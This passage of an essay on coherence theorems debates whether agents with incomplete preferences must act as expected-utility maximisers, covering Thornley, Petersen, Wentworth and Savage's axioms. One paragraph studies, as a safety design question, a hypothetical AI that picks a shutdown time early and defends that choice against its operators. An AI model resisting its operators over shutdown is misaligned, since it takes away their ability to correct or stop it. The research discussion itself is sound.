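Remembering past offers works badly when the agent learns something new. Suppose it pays $100 for the van, and then the city closes the street to vehicles. The old oven is now worth far more than the van under both models, but the rule still forbids the agent to buy it back. The agent could clear its record whenever it received news, but then a dealer who was good at changing the agent's mind could start the money pump again. A commenter on *Let's look for coherence theorems* gives the example of a woman who turns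 down her first suitor, finds every later one worse, and so never marries. The rule also needs a record of all the agent's trades, which separate sessions of a language model don't have by default.

### Thornley's case against the theorems

The last three remedies are directly relevant to the first premise of the coherence argument, that an agent whose choices do not fit expected utility will sometimes make dominated choices. Writers on AI often present this premise as a theorem. In 2023 Thornley argued that none of the theorems they cite establishes it.

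Representation theorems such as Savage's do not involve dominated choices, and Dutch book theorems restrict only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes that the agent's preferences over outcomes are complete and transitive. Thornley also traced the mistake to early work in which Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities. In Thornley's view, Omohundro overlooked completeness and so treated any preferences without cycles as a full ranking.

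Completeness requires that an agent can compare any two options. Thornley argues that an agent that chooses when it must may still fail to meet this requirement, because it may have a gap in its preferences rather than be indifferent. Adding a small bonus to one option can show which it is. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either one once it contains an extra dollar. Someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. The agent that needs both models to agree has a gap of this kind, because adding $100 to the van or the old oven doesn't make up for a difference of $3,000.

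There is a money pump for completeness, in which an agent prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, but cannot compare either with B. It might swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up with A− when it could have kept A. But its preferences don't force it to make both swaps, and Thornley's rule prevents the second. Thornley proves that following the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will face, and it can predict its own later choices. The closed street example shows why the agent needs to know the trades in advance.

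The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives money-pump arguments for all four axioms, including continuity, which Bales thinks has no such argument. Gustafsson's arguments for the three axioms besides completeness assume that completeness holds, so they give an agent with incomplete preferences no reason to satisfy those three.

### In defence of the theorems

One commenter replied that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was odd, because every theorem has assumptions and plain-English descriptions leave some of them out. The commenter also gave a small theorem whose only explicit condition is that nobody can pump the agent. Let A(x, y) be the sum the agent would pay to move from situation x to y, and suppose no circular series of moves has a positive total. If A(x, y) and A(y, z) are both positive, A(z, x) must be negative, since otherwise the three moves would form a pump.

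Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, which is much less than deriving expected utility. The commenter had already conceded that the theorem assumes completeness, because the function A gives a price for every possible move. Both agreed that the premise is true of agents whose preferences are complete and transitive. They still disagreed, partly about whether earlier writers had made an error or only left out an assumption.

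Yudkowsky objected that the important question is whether an agent makes dominated choices, not whether a utility function represents it. A rock never makes a dominated choice because it has no preferences, but it is no threat to the theorems. He asked for an example of something powerful that steers the future, cannot be viewed as maximising expected utility and still avoids dominated choices. Thornley answered with an arbitrarily powerful agent that has a gap between B and both A and A−. Another commenter thought such an agent hardly differs from an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley agreed about a single gap but replied that an agent with many gaps may behave quite differently.

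The fairest criticism seems to be the same commenter's point that Thornley has replaced one set of assumptions with another. An agent can avoid dominated choices by having complete preferences, or by combining incomplete preferences with foresight and a rule about past choices. Both approaches require assumptions, but if both work, the need to avoid dominated choices doesn't determine which kind of agent developers will end up with.

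*Let's look for coherence theorems* tests the premise in a more general form. It conjectures that, for games in which a player may make any number of moves, every strategy that does not maximise expected utility is dominated. It then gives a counterexample in which a player can either refuse to play, which changes nothing, or name a whole number. The player loses if the number matches a hidden one and wins otherwise.

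Refusing is not dominated, because any number the player names might be the hidden one. But it doesn't maximise expected utility. Whatever probabilities the player gives to the infinitely many numbers, some must be so small that naming one of those numbers is worth the risk, however bad losing is. The player can rank winning, refusing and losing against one another, so the example doesn't depend on incomplete preferences.

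A commenter objected that this player passes up free money. The reply was that judging a bet by its odds presupposes the probabilities that the theorem was supposed to derive. The essay adds that the conjecture does hold for one-turn games, by the complete class theorem. This must mean games with finitely many options, since a single turn could consist of naming a number. The essay leaves open whether the conjecture holds for games with a fixed limit on the number of turns.

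### Will an agent fill its gaps?

Wentworth later changed his mind about committees. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) describes two people, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least and David likes it most. John blocks any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they may get stuck with mushroom. They could both do better by agreeing in advance that John will allow the first change and David the second.

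The bakery's agent can make the same kind of bargain between its models. Suppose it expects one of two equally likely situations. In one, it has the old oven and someone offers it the van. In the other, it has the van and someone offers it the new oven. If it refuses whichever offer it gets, it ends up with the old oven or the van, worth $8,500 on average in either model. If it commits to accepting whichever offer it gets, it ends up with the van or the new oven, worth $9,000 on average in either model.

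Whether the agent gains by accepting every offer depends on how often each offer comes. If the second situation is three times as likely as the first, accepting every offer lowers the average in the delivery model from $9,250 to $8,500. In Wentworth and Lorell's solution, the agent always accepts the first offer, but draws lots in advance to commit itself to accepting the second with a probability of one in three. Its chance of ending up with the van stays at three-quarters, and its one-quarter chance of the old oven becomes a one-quarter chance of the new one. The average then rises by $250 in both models.

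Whatever the result of the draw, a utility function now fits the agent's choices. The agent either ranks the new oven above the van and the van above the old oven, or ranks both the new oven and the van above the old oven and doesn't trade between those two. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with such gaps in its preferences has an incentive to make commitments or modify itself until it has a utility function. They add that if real markets have no utility function, someone should be able to make money by arranging the missing contracts.

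The paper presents this as an informal argument and lists several weaknesses. One is that the committee ignores the future when trading but plans for it when signing the contract, although a designer or a training process could do the planning instead. Another is that the two sides must expect the same offers, or no bargain may suit both. Finally, in the bakery example, the commitment fills only the gaps in the agent's preferences between items it expects to be offered, so it doesn't affect anything else the agent might value.

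In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and, when free to choose, it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Petersen proves that an agent with incomplete preferences can meet this standard by choosing between whole plans. At each step, the agent rules out any plan that is worse than another plan still open to it, or that was worse than some alternative at an earlier step. It may follow any of the remaining plans.

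Suppose the bakery's agent knows that it can swap the old oven for the van today and the van for the new oven tomorrow. It can keep the old oven, stop at the van, or make both swaps. It rules out keeping the old oven because that is worse in both models than making both swaps. Either remaining plan avoids the committee's mistake, so the agent doesn't have to decide whether the van or the new oven is better. Petersen extends the result to uncertain outcomes, so the agent would also avoid refusing both offers in the bargaining example, where refusing both is worse on average in both models. The loss that Wentworth and Lorell identified therefore comes from vetoing each trade separately, not from the gap itself.

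Unexpected offers can still fill some gaps in the agent's preferences. Suppose the agent turns down the new oven in favour of the van, and someone then unexpectedly offers it the old oven. The old oven is worse than the new one it turned down, so the agent must keep the van, as though it preferred the van to the old oven. Petersen proves that this effect is limited for agents with transitive preferences and choices that don't involve chance. If the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare options within a group but not across groups, it always remains free to choose at least one option from each group. In this case, those are the best oven and the best van.

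Wentworth objected that Petersen's agent has merely completed its preferences at the start. Once it has picked a plan, it behaves as though it had a full ranking that favours that plan. Petersen replied that the agent might pick another plan if it faced the same options again, so no ranking inferred from its first choice would predict its second.

The dispute matters for AI safety because Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to build agents that don't resist being switched off. If an agent has a preferential gap between being switched off early and late, it may have no reason to spend resources on influencing when it is switched off. Wentworth worried that such an agent would choose one of the two at the start and then defend that choice against its operators. Petersen agreed that a preferential gap alone would not prevent this, and pointed out that Thornley's proposal includes further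 rules for choices under uncertainty.

### When any behaviour maximises utility

The AI researcher Rohin Shah raised a different objection, that the conclusion of the coherence argument can be true of every agent and so can't be used to predict what an agent will do. For any sequence of actions, a utility function can assign 1 to the complete history in which the agent performs them and 0 to every other history. Whatever the agent does, it maximises some utility function of this kind.

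The bakery's agent can count as coherent without treating complete histories as outcomes. An outcome only has to include the question the agent was answering when it got each item. The agent then wants a van when offered a van and an oven when offered an oven, and it paid $100 each time to get what it wanted. If the framing of a question counts as part of the outcome, an agent with conflicting models is coherent by definition and has no reason to adopt any of the four remedies.

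Wentworth replied that it is misleading to say that any behaviour can be made to fit expected utility, because this is true only if outcomes and resources are defined trivially. Even a bacterium searching for food has limited energy, and an observer who has decided what counts as a resource can use a coherence theorem to make predictions about the bacterium that could turn out to be false. We also often know what a system would have done in other circumstances, which makes it harder to invent a utility function that fits.

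Shah largely agreed. He was criticising the abstract argument that an AI system will be dangerous because it is intelligent and intelligent systems are coherent. Adding that the system has limited resources, and cares about things those resources can affect, makes a different argument with more content. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disputes Shah's conclusion, arguing that avoidable losses still put pressure on an agent to change.

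If the bakery's owner decides that only money and equipment count, the agent has lost $200, however it describes its own wishes. The owner could also count some of the agent's actions, such as lying to make a sale, but the list of outcomes must not be based on the choices it is supposed to explain.

The same test applies to a technique in *Why Subagents?*. Wentworth imagines preferring New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. He removes the conflict by splitting "New York" into two states, one for each route. The split is reasonable if the route changes something, such as how wealth is spread among traders in a market. But it explains nothing if the only evidence for the second New York is the behaviour it was introduced to explain.

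In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) draw on Thornley, Petersen and Bales to argue that maximising expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency. They think people learn little about how AI systems will behave by analysing them as expected-utility maximisers. They also argue that developers can build tool-like systems with locally coherent preferences that fit no single utility function.

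### A dominated act that ties for best

*Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, a 2026 essay based on joint work with the researcher Jingni Yang, shows that Savage's axioms do not guarantee that a perfect expected-utility maximiser will avoid dominated choices.

The trouble arises because Savage's theorem assumes a ranking of every act that anyone could define and treats every set of states as an event. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) explains that the resulting probability is only finitely additive, which means that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events are guaranteed to add up correctly only when there are finitely many events.

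Suppose the states are the positive integers. Savage's axioms imply that each state has a probability of zero, although the whole set has a probability of 1. Let act f have a utility of 1/n in state n, and let act g have a utility of zero in every state. Act f is then better than g in every state. But the first N states together have a probability of zero, so the expected utility of f is at most 1/(N + 1). This holds for every N, so the expected utility of f is zero and the agent is indifferent between f and g.

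The essay proves that no preferences can satisfy both Savage's seven postulates and strict dominance when the states form an endless list. Strict dominance requires an agent to prefer option f to option g if f is at least as good in every state and better on some event that affects the agent's choices. For larger infinite sets of states, such as the points on a line, the proof needs the axiom of constructibility, an assumption about sets that can't be proved or refuted from the usual axioms of mathematics. Peter Wakker and Maxwell Stinchcombe found related failures in the 1990s, but the new result covers every probability that Savage's theorem can produce.

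This is consistent with Savage's work on dominance. *On rereading Savage* (2021) notes that, given his first two postulates, the third is equivalent to a dominance principle. That principle protects an agent whose acts have finitely many possible consequences, because the advantage of the better act then cannot shrink towards zero from one state to the next. For example, a bakery that keeps its accounts in whole cents and has a limit on how much it can earn will never have the problem.

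The agent might give up f for g without compensation, but this failure is not a money pump because the agent's preferences contain no cycle. The essay leaves open whether anyone could exploit the indifference further, and it describes the implications for AI as speculative.

The standard fix is to require countable additivity, meaning that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs must equal the sum of their probabilities. An event that affects the agent's choices then cannot consist of a list of states that each have probability zero, and expected utility respects strict dominance. But the theory must then be limited to a suitable collection of events, called a sigma-algebra, and to acts defined on them. An agent that relies on it therefore has no ranking of some acts that Savage wanted to include.
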